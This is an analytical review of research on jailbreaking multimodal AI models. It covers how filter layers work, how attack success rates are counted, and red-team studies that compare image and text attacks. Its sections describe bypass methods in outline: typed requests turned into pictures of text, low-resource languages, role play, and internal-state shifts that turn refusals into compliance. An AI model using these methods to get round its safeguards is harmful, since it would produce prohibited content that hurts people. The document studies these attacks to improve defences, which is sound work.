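# Why safety guardrails on multimodal models are easier to circumvent than text-only guardrails

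## What guardrails do, and how to compare them across text, images and sound

Guardrails are the trained behaviours and added filters that developers use to try to stop a generative AI model from producing prohibited content, such as working instructions for a weapon or sexual images of a real person. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to produce such content anyway. Companies first built guardrails for chatbots that read and wrote only text. Many of their products are now multimodal, meaning that they also take in or produce pictures, speech or video. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reported that people were making 4 billion pictures a week with the company's tools, including ChatGPT. Researchers often say that multimodal models' guardrails are easier to get past than those of text-only models, but whether this is true depends on which layer of protection a test reaches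 and how the testers count.

### One request, two chatbots

Suppose someone asks a text-only chatbot to write a recruitment leaflet for a violent extremist group. A classifier called a prompt filter may check the words of the request before the model generates anything. If the request passes, it goes to the language model, which the developer has trained to decline such requests. Developers usually do this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and training makes the well-rated kind more likely. Many also add adversarial training, in which they collect jailbreaks and train the model to handle them properly. When the training works, the model declines in words, which is known as a model-level refusal. If the model writes the leaflet anyway, an output filter can still check the text and withhold it. When either filter blocks the request or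 the answer, the user sees a system-level refusal, which is an error message or no response at all.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad review of the research, describes training the model to be safer as a first line of defence and external safeguards as a second, and notes that developers increasingly combine them. Some attackers can still get past each of them. Adversarial training needs specific examples of failure, so attackers can find new ones before developers train against them. One crowd-sourced effort gathered more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Filters are weakest against attacks tuned to defeat them. Anyone who downloads an open model gets its trained refusals but not the filters, which run on the developer's servers.

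Now the same person asks a chatbot that can draw for the leaflet as an illustrated poster. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), the safety document for the image feature that ChatGPT gained in March 2025, describes the checks on such a request. The chat model reads the request and can refuse to call the image generator. If it calls the generator, classifiers check the prompt and any uploaded pictures. Once a picture exists, further classifiers and a "safety-focused reasoning monitor", a multimodal model that OpenAI trained on its content policies, decide whether to show it to the user. The order of these checks varies between versions, but only the chat model can explain its decision in words.

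To measure what that layer adds, OpenAI replayed thousands of conversations in which outside red teamers, people a developer brings in to attack its own system, had tried to get prohibited images. With the filters alone, 95.5% of the results stayed within policy, which left few violations for the chat model to catch. Adding the chat model's refusals raised the figure to 97.1%, but it also raised over-refusal, the blocking of harmless requests, from 5.9% to 14.4%. OpenAI gave no figure for the chat model without filters, so the test doesn't show how much it would have caught alone.

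The filters overlap too. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports a test of a later version with prompts that the company wrote to provoke violations. The prompts produced 685 pictures that broke its rules. The check on the prompt would have caught 77.2% of them and the check on the picture 87.3%. Together they would have caught 96.1%, missing 27 pictures.

A request does not always pass through every stage of a system. In a post titled *API Issue* on OpenAI's developer forum, a programmer complained that requests which always succeeded in ChatGPT failed when sent straight to the image generator. The generator returned an error code and the message "Your request was rejected by the safety system." This is only one developer's complaint, and it concerns too much blocking, but it suggests that the same company's image tools can behave differently depending on how a request is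 sent. That matters when interpreting any benchmark that counts refusals, as *UniSAFE* (2026) does across seven types of task.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes the original ChatGPT voice mode as a chain of three models: one transcribed the user's speech, a language model answered the transcript, and a third read the answer aloud. Guardrails built for text can work on such a transcript unchanged, although it omits tone of voice. Newer voice models process sound directly. GPT-Live, which OpenAI released in July 2026, listens and talks at the same time, so an output filter cannot wait for a finished answer. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), the system runs its checks as the conversation unfolds and can steer or interrupt the reply, play a spoken safety message or end the call. A listener may therefore hear the beginning of an answer that a text filter would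 have withheld entirely. Transcripts remain useful for checking sound. For its video generator Sora 2, OpenAI runs the transcript of the soundtrack through safety models along with the frames.

### Three kinds of system

A vision-language model (VLM) takes text and images and answers in text. Liu, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses against Multimodal Generative Models*, describe three parts: an encoder that turns the picture into a compact set of numbers, a connecting layer that maps those numbers into the space in which the language model represents words, and the language model itself, which processes the picture and text together. Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, describe the same process in more general terms. Each input X becomes a representation Z = E(X), a fusion function combines the representations,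 and a decoder produces the output. Some systems replace the connecting layer with a separate model that first describes the picture in words. In other systems, the content of the picture reaches the language model without ever becoming text, so a text-only prompt filter cannot check it. The answer is still ordinary text, so the usual output filters apply to it.

Text-to-image models such as Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and the DALL·E series turn a description into a picture. Most use diffusion, starting from random noise and removing a little of it at each step, while a text encoder converts the description into numbers that guide the process towards a matching image. Such a model returns an image whatever the request, so it has no way to decline. A developer can leave certain material out of the training data or put filters around the model, but for a model to refuse the request in words,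 the developer has to place another model in front.

A unified multimodal model both interprets and generates images. *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?* (2025) distinguishes three designs. In the autoregressive design, a tokenizer cuts images into units that the model handles like words, and a single network predicts the next text or image unit. A decoder then converts the predicted image units into a picture, as *Can Unified Generation and Understanding Models Maintain Semantic Equivalence* (2026) explains. A "deep fusion" model also uses one network for text and images but produces the picture by diffusion. In "shallow fusion", a VLM sends its internal numbers, which no text filter can read, to a separate diffusion generator.

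Customers rarely know which design they are using. OpenAI described its 2025 image generator as native to the chat model, unlike DALL·E, but its account of the safety checks still has the chat model calling a tool. For guardrails, the design matters less than whether the model is a commercial product or is tested on its own. *Does Unification Come at a Cost?* (2026), which introduces the safety benchmark Uni-SafeBench, groups downloadable models such as Bagel and Janus with the commercial systems GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 as unified models. Tests of a downloaded model measure its training, while tests of a commercial system measure training and filters together, and the tester usually cannot separate them.

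### Counting successes

Most studies report an attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of attempted harmful requests that end in output judged harmful. Researchers differ over what counts as an attempt or a success.

In a hypothetical test, a team sends 100 harmful requests to a chatbot, five times each, and collects 500 outputs. A judge, the person or model that decides what counts as harmful, finds 20 severely harmful outputs, which come from 16 of the requests. Another 60 outputs are mildly harmful. In total, 50 of the 100 requests produce at least one mildly or severely harmful output.

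| What counts as success | Each try counts as an attempt | Five tries count as one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Severe harm only | 20 of 500 = 4% | 16 of 100 = 16% |
| Mild or severe harm | 80 of 500 = 16% | 50 of 100 = 50% |

The chatbot and its outputs are the same in all four cells. If one team published the 4% for a text model and another published 50%, counted the other way, for an image model, a reader could easily conclude that guardrails are twelve times easier to circumvent with images.

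Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examine one such mismatch in a published study, which reported success rates of 89% and 31% for two jailbreak methods. The higher rate counted an attack as successful if at least one of 392 responses was harmful, while the lower rate used a single response per request. If one try succeeds with probability p, then at least one of K independent tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. A request that works once in a hundred times therefore has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. Both ways of counting are useful, since a determined attacker does try again, but they measure different things.

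The choice of denominator can also mislead. In the Images 2.0 test, 27 violating pictures got past both filters, which is 3.9% of the 685 violating pictures and 0.9% of all 3,112 pictures generated. OpenAI ran the same prompts in a second mode, in which the model reasons before it draws. In that mode 58 violating pictures got through, which is 12.5% of the violating pictures and 0.8% of all pictures. The reasoning mode therefore let through about three times the share of violating pictures, but they made up about the same share of all pictures. This is because the reasoning mode more often turned a bad request into an acceptable picture, so the filters had fewer violations to catch, and they caught a smaller share of them. The share of violating pictures that get through is the better measure of how good the filters are, while the share of all pictures is the better measure of what users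 could see.

The measured attack success rate (ASR) also depends on the judge's errors. Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected ASR equals TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α), where α is the true rate of harmful output, TPR is the share of harmful outputs that the judge correctly flags, and FPR is the share of harmless outputs that it flags by mistake. In their example, two systems both produce harmful output half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the outputs of each. Yet the measured rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge misses more harm in the first system and raises more false alarms in the second. Such differences can distort a comparison between text and image outputs, so the judge needs to be calibrated against human verdicts on each kind separately.

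### What "easier" can mean

The claim about multimodal guardrails runs three questions together, and a yes to one of them implies nothing about the others.

One question is whether harmful requests get past guardrails more often as images or speech than as typed text. A team can test this by giving one model the same requests in both forms and judging the written answers by the same standard. A VLM is enough for the test with images. The evidence is thinner for speech than for images. Of the 65 studies that Jain and colleagues tabulated, 58 involve images or video and nine involve audio. Some tests with spoken requests don't make the needed comparison. For example, OpenAI turned written test prompts into speech for GPT-Live, but compared the results with those of its older voice models, not with results for the same prompts typed.

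Another question is whether harmful content gets through more often as an image than as text. A unified model allows the cleanest test, because researchers can give one system the same typed request twice, asking once for a paragraph and once for an image. Testing a text-to-image model alone shows only how often harmful images get through.

The remaining question is whether an image service as a whole product, including all its filters, is less protected than a text chatbot with all of its own. Most people probably have this comparison in mind when they hear the claim, but its causes are the hardest to trace because two products differ in many ways besides the medium. For example, a weak model behind good filters can be safer than a well-trained model with none.

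A fair comparison holds four things constant: the harm sought, the model, the judge and the number of tries. Tries are harder to count with image services, because one request can return several pictures. The programmer on OpenAI's forum had asked for six pictures in one request, and noted that such a request sometimes returns fewer than six without an error. If one picture among six is bad, the tester has to decide whether that is one success in one attempt or one in six. Testing a text chatbot that gives a single reply doesn't involve this choice, so it provides no rule to follow.

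Holding the model constant is harder. Even within one product, a request for a picture goes through checks that a request for a paragraph does not. Drawing is also a different skill from writing, so a model that cannot draw what the user asked for will look safe. Even among capable systems, similar rates can result from different behaviour. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* reports that with GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, one of the two models it gives results for, 0.52% of the adversarial sexual prompts and 0.36% of the hateful ones ended in a violating picture that the user would have seen. The filters blocked 89.1% of the sexual prompts but 11.9% of the hateful ones. For most of the remaining hateful prompts, the model drew something acceptable.

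Matching the harm sought is the condition that researchers can least often meet. Even in text, many test sets define harm loosely. In one that Chouldechova and colleagues checked, only one of ten "harmful" political prompts clearly broke OpenAI's policy. Matching is harder across media, because text often does harm by giving instructions, while images often do harm through what they depict. A written recipe for an explosive is dangerous because a reader can follow it, but a picture of the explosion doesn't teach anyone to make the explosive. A fake nude photograph of a classmate does damage that a sentence describing the same scene mostly does not.

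Some harms, such as the extremist leaflet and harmful diagrams, exist in both forms. When OpenAI tried to get Images 2.0 to draw infographics that would help a novice make dangerous substances, a bioweapons expert judged a few of them accurate enough to be potentially useful. For Images 2.5, OpenAI took questions from its language model tests, had the image model write its answers inside a picture, and graded them by the same criteria as text. That comes close to holding the harm constant, though the test measured the model's knowledge rather than its refusals. Researchers who test only shared harms get a clean comparison but leave out much of what makes each medium dangerous. If they test each medium on its own harms, part of any gap in ASR will come from the choice of requests and the judge's threshold in each medium.

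## The same harmful requests with and without an image: human red-team tests

Appen, a company that collects and labels data for AI developers, gave the same harmful requests, with and without an image, to two generations of vision-language models from four developers. Its three papers on these tests give twelve pairs of attack success rates (ASRs), each for one model in one language. In eight of the twelve, the requests succeeded less often with an image than as text alone. In another study, which turned typed requests into pictures of text, the pictures succeeded more often than the typed requests in nearly every case.

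### How Appen built its test

In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (Van Doren and Ford, 2025), 26 experienced red teamers wrote 363 harmful scenarios in US English. Of these, 167 concerned illegal activities, 128 unethical behaviour and 68 disinformation. For each scenario, the red teamer picked a verbal tactic, such as role play, and used it in both a text-only version and a version with a still image.

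In 211 of the scenarios, a harmless picture accompanied harmful text. In 89, the picture contained harmful text. In the other 63, the picture itself was harmful and came with a harmless or ambiguous caption.

Some pairs of requests match more closely than others. In one published example, the typed words are identical and the text-only version just omits the picture. In another, the text-only version names a person whom the image version shows in a photograph. A third pair matches less closely, because the image version asks the model to choose among the people in a photograph, while the text-only version asks the same question without offering anyone to choose from. That text-only version gives the model less information and probably less chance to do harm.

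Van Doren and Ford sent all 726 prompts to four models through the developers' APIs, with no follow-up messages. Seventeen raters then scored the answers for harm from 1 ("not at all harmful") to 5 ("extremely harmful"), without knowing which model had answered or whether the prompt had included an image. Any rating above 1 counted as a success for the attacker. This threshold is low, since the scale defines a 2 as "minor, negligible impact". The published ASRs are shares of ratings rather than answers. If three people give an answer a 2 and six give it a 1, that answer adds three successes and six failures.

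### Results by model

The first four models had an attack success rate (ASR) of 30.3% with an image and 35.0% without, although Van Doren and Ford had expected images to make the attacks more effective. For *Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026), Ford, Van Doren and colleagues gave the same scenarios to the models' successors between October 2025 and January 2026. They also had native speakers translate every scenario into Mexican Spanish, and collected the answers in each language separately. Nine native speakers of each language rated the answers, producing 52,272 ratings.

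The table shows the results for OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, Mistral's Pixtral and Alibaba's Qwen. Each cell gives the ASR with an image, then the ASR for text alone.

| Model family | Older model, English | Newer model, English | Newer model, Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT (4o, then 5) | 8.4% / 30.1% | 18.6% / 17.7% | 12.0% / 10.5% |
| Claude Sonnet (3.5, then 4.5) | 7.0% / 14.3% | 10.9% / 11.6% | 10.5% / 12.3% |
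| Pixtral (12B, then Large) | 61.2% / 63.6% | 45.5% / 55.4% | 30.7% / 33.3% |
| Qwen (VL Plus, then Omni) | 45.4% / 31.9% | 31.9% / 30.5% | 34.8% / 36.4% |
| All four | 30.3% / 35.0% | 26.7% / 28.8% | 22.0% / 23.1% |

(Ford and colleagues print 22.6% as the overall Spanish rate with an image, but their rates for the four models average 22.0%.)

Across both languages, the newer models had an ASR of 24.4% with an image and 26.0% without. This contradicts the usual claim that images make guardrails easier to circumvent, but it doesn't show that images protect a model. The researchers found no credible overall effect (the 95% interval included zero). The choice of model mattered far more. For English requests with an image, the ASR was about four times as high for Pixtral Large as for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

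The averages also hide large effects in opposite directions. Among the older models, adding an image cut GPT-4o's ASR by more than two thirds but raised Qwen VL Plus's by almost half. Whether images appeared to weaken or strengthen guardrails therefore depended on which of these models was tested. Among the newer models, only Pixtral Large showed a credible difference in English, and it did better with images.

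GPT-4o seems to have looked safe with images largely because it declined to engage with them. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) separated generic refusals, such as a bare statement that the model can't help, from answers that dealt with the request harmlessly. Raters judged GPT-4o's response to be a generic refusal in 63% of their ratings. The researchers' statistical model estimated the chance of such a refusal at 83% with an image in the prompt and 40% without one. For GPT-5, only 0.4% of ratings were generic refusals, and its ASR was nearly the same with and without images.

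Raters considered most of Claude's answers harmless but not generic refusals, so Ford and colleagues' counts don't support their claim that high refusal rates explain its low ASR. Raters marked 12.9% of their ratings of Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 1.4% of those of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as generic refusals, far below the figures for GPT-4o and both Qwen models. However, the two categories were hard to tell apart. In the first round, more than half of the raters' disagreements about Claude were over whether an answer was a generic refusal or was harmless for another reason.

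### Whether the newer models are safer

The two 2026 papers appear to report conflicting trends. In February, Ford and colleagues reported that the ASR had risen by 8 percentage points for GPT and 10 for Claude, and fallen for Pixtral and Qwen. In May, they reported that it had fallen in three of the four families, including GPT, and barely changed for Claude.

Part of the May decline comes from an uneven comparison. The researchers compared the newer models' average across English and Spanish with the older models' results in English alone. Because GPT-5 and Pixtral Large had lower ASRs in Spanish, including Spanish made their progress look larger. The English results alone give a fairer comparison:

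| Model family | Older model, English | Newer model, both languages | Newer model, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 19.2% | 14.7% | 18.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 10.7% | 11.3% | 11.3% |
| Pixtral | 62.4% | 41.2% | 50.5% |
| Qwen | 38.6% | 33.4% | 31.2% |

Three of the four families still improve, but GPT's fall in ASR shrinks from 4.5 points to about 1 and Pixtral's from 21 points to 12, while Qwen's grows slightly. GPT's change is small because two large changes nearly cancel out. Its ASR fell from 30.1% to 17.7% for text alone but rose from 8.4% to 18.6% with an image. Against OpenAI's newer model, images gave an attacker almost no advantage over text.

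The remaining disagreement between the papers comes from the raters. The February paper used twelve people to rate the newer models' English answers. The May paper used nine English raters, chosen from a pool of twelve so that the English and Spanish panels would be the same size and similar in age and gender. GPT-5's English ASR is 27% in the February paper and 18% in the May paper, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's is 19% and 11%.

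Neither paper reports the other three raters' judgments separately, but subtraction gives an estimate. If the nine gave the same ratings in both papers, the other three must have judged about 52% of GPT-5's answers and 43% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's to be at least mildly harmful. These three strict raters would then account for all of the reported rise for GPT and nearly all of the rise for Claude.

The low bar for success made this possible. About half of the ratings that counted against GPT-5 in February were 2s. If only ratings of 3 or more count, GPT's rate falls from 15.2% to 12.7% between generations, even with all twelve raters, while Claude's still rises from 5.7% to 8.2%. At the top of the scale, the share of "extremely harmful" ratings fell from 5.2% for GPT-4o to 1.4% for GPT-5.

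A deeper problem is that different people rated the two generations. The February analysis includes 29 raters, the sum of 17 from the first round and 12 from the second, so apparently nobody rated both. A change in ASR could therefore come from the models or the raters. The comparison between prompts with and without an image is much more reliable, because the same people rated both versions. The result was also similar when the panel changed. With all twelve raters, GPT-5's ASR was 27% with an image and 26% without, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 19% with an image and 20% without.

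### English and Spanish

Switching from English to Spanish affected the models differently. The ASR fell from 50.5% to 32.0% for Pixtral Large and from 18.1% to 11.2% for GPT-5. It stayed at about 11% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and rose from 31.2% to 35.6% for Qwen Omni. Pixtral Large was the most vulnerable model in English, but Qwen Omni was the most vulnerable in Spanish. Ford and colleagues point out that leniency among Spanish-speaking raters can't alone explain this reversal, since it would have lowered every model's ASR. They conclude that developers can't use English results to rank models for Spanish-speaking users, which seems right for these models.

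They conclude, more ambitiously, that verbal tactics such as role play are less effective in Spanish, while harmful images are more effective. They suggest this is because developers train refusals mostly with human feedback on English text, which ties the models' behaviour to English rhetoric, whereas images depend less on language. If so, guardrails against words and images would fail through separate mechanisms.

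The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds because the key figures are relative. The odds of success in scenarios with a harmful picture were 1.38 times the odds in scenarios with text inside a picture in English, and 2.19 times in Spanish. The researchers report the ratio of these figures, about 1.58, as the gain for harmful pictures. This means that scenarios with harmful pictures did better in Spanish relative to scenarios with text inside a picture, not that they succeeded more often in Spanish than in English. Across all prompts with images, three of the four models had a lower ASR in Spanish, and only Qwen Omni's was higher. The decline for role play is also relative, since the researchers measured it against prompts that used distracting noise.

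The analysis also seems to label both versions of a scenario by the kind of picture in the image version, so answers to text-only prompts contribute to the estimate for "harmful pictures". A group of scenarios could do relatively well in Spanish because of its subject matter, with or without the pictures.

The proposed mechanism is also hard to reconcile with the result. If models learn to recognise manipulation mainly in English, manipulation should work better in Spanish, but Ford and colleagues found that it worked less well. Their account could still hold if training makes models more responsive to English persuasion, rather than more wary of it. The study measured only the models' answers, so it can't distinguish between these two effects.

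A simpler possibility is that translation made some prompts less persuasive. Ford and colleagues reply that a general loss of persuasiveness would have weakened the picture attacks too. But they showed only a relative gain for pictures, so their reply doesn't rule out this explanation, and they acknowledge that translation may have affected some tactics more than others.

In the direct comparison in Spanish, the observed differences between prompts with and without an image were smaller, at 1.5 to 2.6 points, though all four models showed a credible difference. GPT-5 was the only model with a higher ASR when the prompt included an image.

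### Showing the request as a picture of text

Derner and Batistič (2025), in *Beyond Words*, tested a narrower use of images. They drew three random samples of 140 harmful requests from AttaQ, an existing collection of 1,402 prompts, with 20 from each of seven categories of harm. They machine-translated the samples from English into six other languages. Each model received every request both as ordinary text and as a picture of that text, in black type on a white background. The picture came with no typed instructions. They also repeated both versions with a standard jailbreak message before the request.

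The researchers ran the test in June 2025 on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen2-VL 72B. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was a refusal and whether it was harmful or inappropriate. The researchers checked a subset of its judgments by hand and found them accurate overall.

The table shows the ASR without the jailbreak message. In each cell, the first figure is for typed text and the second is for the same text presented as an image. The last column averages the three models' published figures.

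| Language | GPT-4.1 mini | Llama 4 Scout | Qwen2-VL 72B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1% / 5% | 11% / 4% | 2% / 3% | 4.7% / 4.0% |
| Spanish | 1% / 10% | 2% / 4% | 1% / 2% | 1.3% / 5.3% |
| French | 1% / 13% | 4% / 8% | 1% / 4% | 2.0% / 8.3% |
| German | 2% / 19% | 5% / 5% | 4% / 7% | 3.7% / 10.3% |
| Valencian | 1% / 32% | 3% / 6% | 5% / 16% | 3.0% / 18.0% |
| Czech | 1% / 15% | 4% / 19% | 2% / 22% | 2.3% / 18.7% |
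| Slovenian | 2% / 21% | 5% / 22% | 9% / 29% | 5.3% / 24.0% |

Adding images raised the attack success rate (ASR) in 19 of the 21 combinations of model and language. The average across all 21 rose from about 3% to 13%. The largest increases were in Slovenian, Czech and Valencian, which Derner and Batistič describe as lower-resource languages, meaning there is less text in them to train on.

Harmful requests succeeded much more often only when they were both written in Slovenian and shown as pictures. Typed Slovenian requests succeeded about as often as typed English ones, and English requests succeeded slightly less often as pictures than as text. In Slovenian, the average refusal rate fell from 76% for typed requests to 53% for pictures, a drop slightly larger than the rise in harmful answers.

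Machine translation may have made some requests clumsy or ambiguous, which complicates comparisons between languages. It is less likely to explain the gap between typed and pictured requests, because both used the same translation. GPT-4o, the judge, may also complicate language comparisons by misjudging Slovenian answers more often than English ones. But it judged the answers to typed and pictured requests in the same way, so its errors are also less likely to explain the gap between them.

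Adding the jailbreak message to a picture did not reliably make the attack more successful. With GPT-4.1 mini, the message lowered the ASR for pictures in six of the seven languages and left it unchanged in Slovenian. Derner and Batistič suggest that the message may have made the model more likely to treat the request as suspicious, but they didn't test this.

One defence they propose is to extract the text from each picture and run it through the usual text checks. Their results suggest that this could work well against this attack, since the three models rarely complied with the same requests when they were typed. It would not catch a harmful photograph that contains no words.

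### Why the results differ

In English, the two studies' results are closer to each other than their conclusions suggest. The newer models Appen tested had an attack success rate of 28.8% for text and 26.7% with an image, while Derner and Batistič found averages of 4.7% for text and 4.0% with an image. Neither result supports a general claim that adding an image makes English requests more likely to succeed. Derner and Batistič found their largest effects in languages that Appen did not test.

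Spanish is the only other language in both studies, and there the averages do move in opposite directions. Derner and Batistič's rose from 1.3% to 5.3% when the request was turned into a picture, while Appen's fell from 23.1% to 22.0% when the prompt included an image. The studies tested different models, which may explain some of the disagreement. Most of Derner and Batistič's increase comes from GPT-4.1 mini, and GPT-5, the OpenAI model in Appen's test, also did slightly worse with images in Spanish. Appen's results also show that even successive models from one developer can respond to images very differently.

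How the image is used probably matters more. Derner and Batistič put the whole request in the picture, so a guardrail that works only on typed words had nothing to check. In 211 of Appen's 363 scenarios (58%), the harmful words stayed in the typed text and the picture accompanied them. A prompt filter could still check those words, and the model could still respond to them as it had been trained to do in text. There is little reason to expect a harmless picture to defeat either safeguard, except perhaps by distracting the model. Averaging these scenarios with the others could hide a weakness in cases where the picture contains the harmful content.

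The requests also differed in kind. Derner and Batistič mostly converted existing requests without disguising them, and the models refused most of them as text. A picture could therefore make a large difference by preventing the model from recognising an obvious request. Appen's red teamers had already written each scenario to get past the guardrails, and many of the text versions succeeded, so there was less room for a picture to increase the success rate.

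Success also varied widely between scenarios. In Ford and colleagues' analysis, a scenario one standard deviation above the average had almost six times the average scenario's odds of success, and differences between scenarios accounted for more of the variation than differences between models. Another red team using the same models and rules might have obtained quite different rates.

Appen counted every answer rated "mildly harmful" or worse as a success, whereas Derner and Batistič asked a model for a single yes or no. This explains much of the difference in overall success rates, but probably less of the difference in the effect of images, because each team applied its own standard to both versions of a request. A low threshold could still hide an effect if images changed the number of severely harmful answers but not the number of mildly harmful ones.

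Appen's 89 scenarios with text inside a picture come closest to Derner and Batistič's test. In the May analysis, they were the least successful of the three groups, and scenarios with a harmless picture had twice their odds of success. This may not count against the idea that pictures of text are especially effective, because the analysis compares different scenarios and appears to include their text-only versions. The red teamers may have written weaker requests for this group. Comparing the ASRs of those 89 scenarios with and without the picture would be more informative. The Appen papers don't report this comparison, but the company has published its ratings, so other researchers could calculate it.

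## What happens to a language model's refusals when it learns to see and hear

Developers build most open vision-language models (VLMs) by connecting an image encoder to a text-only chatbot that already refuses harmful requests, then training the combination on image tasks. This training can weaken the refusals, even for requests that contain no image. An image can also change the model's internal state so that it does not refuse a request it would refuse without the image. Both effects are large in some older open models, but in several newer models an image, even a blank one, makes refusals more likely.

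### Building a vision-language model

Developers usually start with a safety-trained language model such as Meta's Llama 2 Chat. In the first stage, they keep the language model's weights fixed and train the connecting layer on captioned pictures until the encoder's output fits the space in which the language model represents words. Typed requests should still get the same answers as before, because the language model hasn't changed.

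In the second stage, the developer trains the language model too, on questions and answers about pictures. This can weaken its refusals, because the examples mostly reward it for answering and little in the training maintains its habit of refusing.

Safety training on harmful combinations of text and images could restore the model's refusals, but developers often do little of it. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini, 2026) explains that unsafe image-text examples are harder to collect than unsafe text, so vision-language models typically inherit their refusals from the language model.

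The language model learned to refuse from text alone, so a picture can put the finished model in a state that its safety training never covered.

A text-only test helps separate the effect of the training from the effect of the image. If a VLM refuses fewer typed requests than the original language model did, the training must be the cause, since there is no image to interfere.

### Refusals lost in training

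*How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) reports this test on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 Chat. The researchers first removed unsafe examples from the visual training data, using one classifier for the text and another for the images. The average attack success rate (ASR) on two text-only benchmarks still rose from 10.4% to 54.4%. The finished model's ASR was 96.2% on three benchmarks with images.

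The model remained about as good at ordinary language tasks. It also refused fewer harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill a Python process, with the share falling from 68.0% to 19.6%. Visual training therefore seems to have made the model more willing to answer in general. Llama 2 Chat was extremely cautious to begin with, so its refusal rate had further to fall than a typical model's.

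Other researchers found smaller losses. *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (2024) compares LLaVA-1.5 7B, a widely studied open VLM, with Vicuna, the language model it is built on. The ASR for typed requests rose from 9.5% to 26.5% on one test set, but only from 3.3% to 6.5% on another. Removing harmful examples from the training data did not prevent the loss here either. *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs* (Zou, Kang and colleagues, 2025) cites two more studies that found minimal losses.

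Lee and colleagues cite earlier evidence that further training often weakens a language model's refusals, so a text-only chatbot that a customer has adapted can have the same problem. Every VLM built to this recipe, however, has gone through further training.

Testing with images may reveal damage that is harder to see with text alone. Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, trained Gemma 3 4B, a small vision-language model from Google, on 1,500 conversations about photographs of faces in which the answers were racist stereotypes. They then asked it unrelated questions, and another model scored the worst of three answers to each from 0 to 100, where higher scores meant more harmful behaviour. The average was 70.7 for questions with images and 41.2 for questions without. When the training adjusted far fewer parameters, the averages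 were 39.1 with images and 1.2 without, so a text-only test of that version would have missed almost all the damage.

That comparison is not a matched one, however. The two sets contained different questions, and all of the harmful training examples included a photograph, so the questions with images resembled the training more closely. Harmful training on text alone might have produced the opposite gap. (The paper also gives exactly the same score, 39.12, for a separate experiment with less harmful data, so one of the two figures may be a mistake.)

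### How an image moves the model's internal state

At each layer, a language model's state is a list of numbers, which researchers treat as a point in space. To find the "refusal direction", they average the states for many requests the model refuses and subtract the average for many requests it answers. According to *Compositional Unalignment* (2026), which reviews this research, removing that direction from a model's states disables refusal and adding it induces refusal, although later studies found that refusal involves several directions.

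To measure the effect of an image, researchers run the same request with and without it and subtract one state from the other:

Δh = h(text and image) − h(text)

This shift affects refusal through its component along the refusal direction, s = Δh · r, where r is the refusal direction scaled to length 1. *Dynamic Token Reweighting for Robust Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses such a component to estimate how far a picture moves a request from refusal towards an answer.

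Suppose a model had only two dimensions and the refusal direction r were (1, 0). A harmful request has the state (4, 1) as text and (1, 5) with an image, so the image shifts the state by (−3, 4). The shift's component along r is −3, which means the state has moved three units away from refusal. The movement of 4 in the other dimension might just encode what the picture shows. Dividing −3 by the shift's length, 5, gives −0.6, the cosine of the angle between the shift and r. The cosine is easier to compare across layers and models than the component itself.

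Zou and colleagues measured such shifts in LLaVA-1.5 7B and MiniGPT-4 7B. They made a text-only version of each request by replacing the picture with a caption, which kept the content similar. They trained simple classifiers to tell harmful requests from harmless ones using only the model's internal states. The classifiers were right about 90% of the time for text but only about 65% for requests with images. A classifier trained on text requests marked about 70% of the harmful requests with images as safe.

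For harmful requests that succeeded, the average shift pointed strongly in the "safe" direction, with a cosine above 0.7, compared with below 0.2 for those that failed. Zou and colleagues conclude that an image makes the model represent a harmful request as safer than it is.

Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*. They point out that the evidence comes mainly from tests in which researchers move the harmful part of a request from the text to the picture, so the new wording, rather than the image, might explain why the model complies. Some harms, such as fraud, are also hard to infer from a picture.

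Wei and colleagues kept the typed request explicitly harmful and added an image. In three open models, the internal states for harmful requests remained distinct from those for harmless ones, even when the model complied. Many of the harmful answers also contained safety warnings. They conclude that these models detect the harm but fail to refuse.

To test this, they calculated the direction from the average refused state to the average state in which the model complied. Whenever an image moved the state far enough in that direction, they subtracted that part of the shift. On the HADES benchmark, with computer-generated pictures related to the requests, this cut LLaVA-1.5 7B's ASR from 77.3% to 12.2% and ShareGPT4V 7B's from 58.1% to 2.8%. LLaVA's scores on two ordinary image benchmarks stayed the same, and its score on a third fell by half a point. Shifting the states of refused requests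 toward compliance turned between 68% and 80% of the refusals into harmful answers.

This is good evidence that the direction controls refusal in LLaVA. The evidence that the model detects harm is weaker. Wei and colleagues found the warnings by searching for keywords, and a model can produce a stock warning without assessing the request. Both groups also rely on classifiers that read the model's states, and *Compositional Unalignment* cites research in which directions found by such classifiers had no effect on a model's behaviour.

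The two accounts may describe different requests. A model can fail to recognize harm that appears only in a picture, and fixing this requires better recognition of harmful images. It can also recognize harm in typed text and still not refuse, in which case recognition needs to trigger refusal more reliably.

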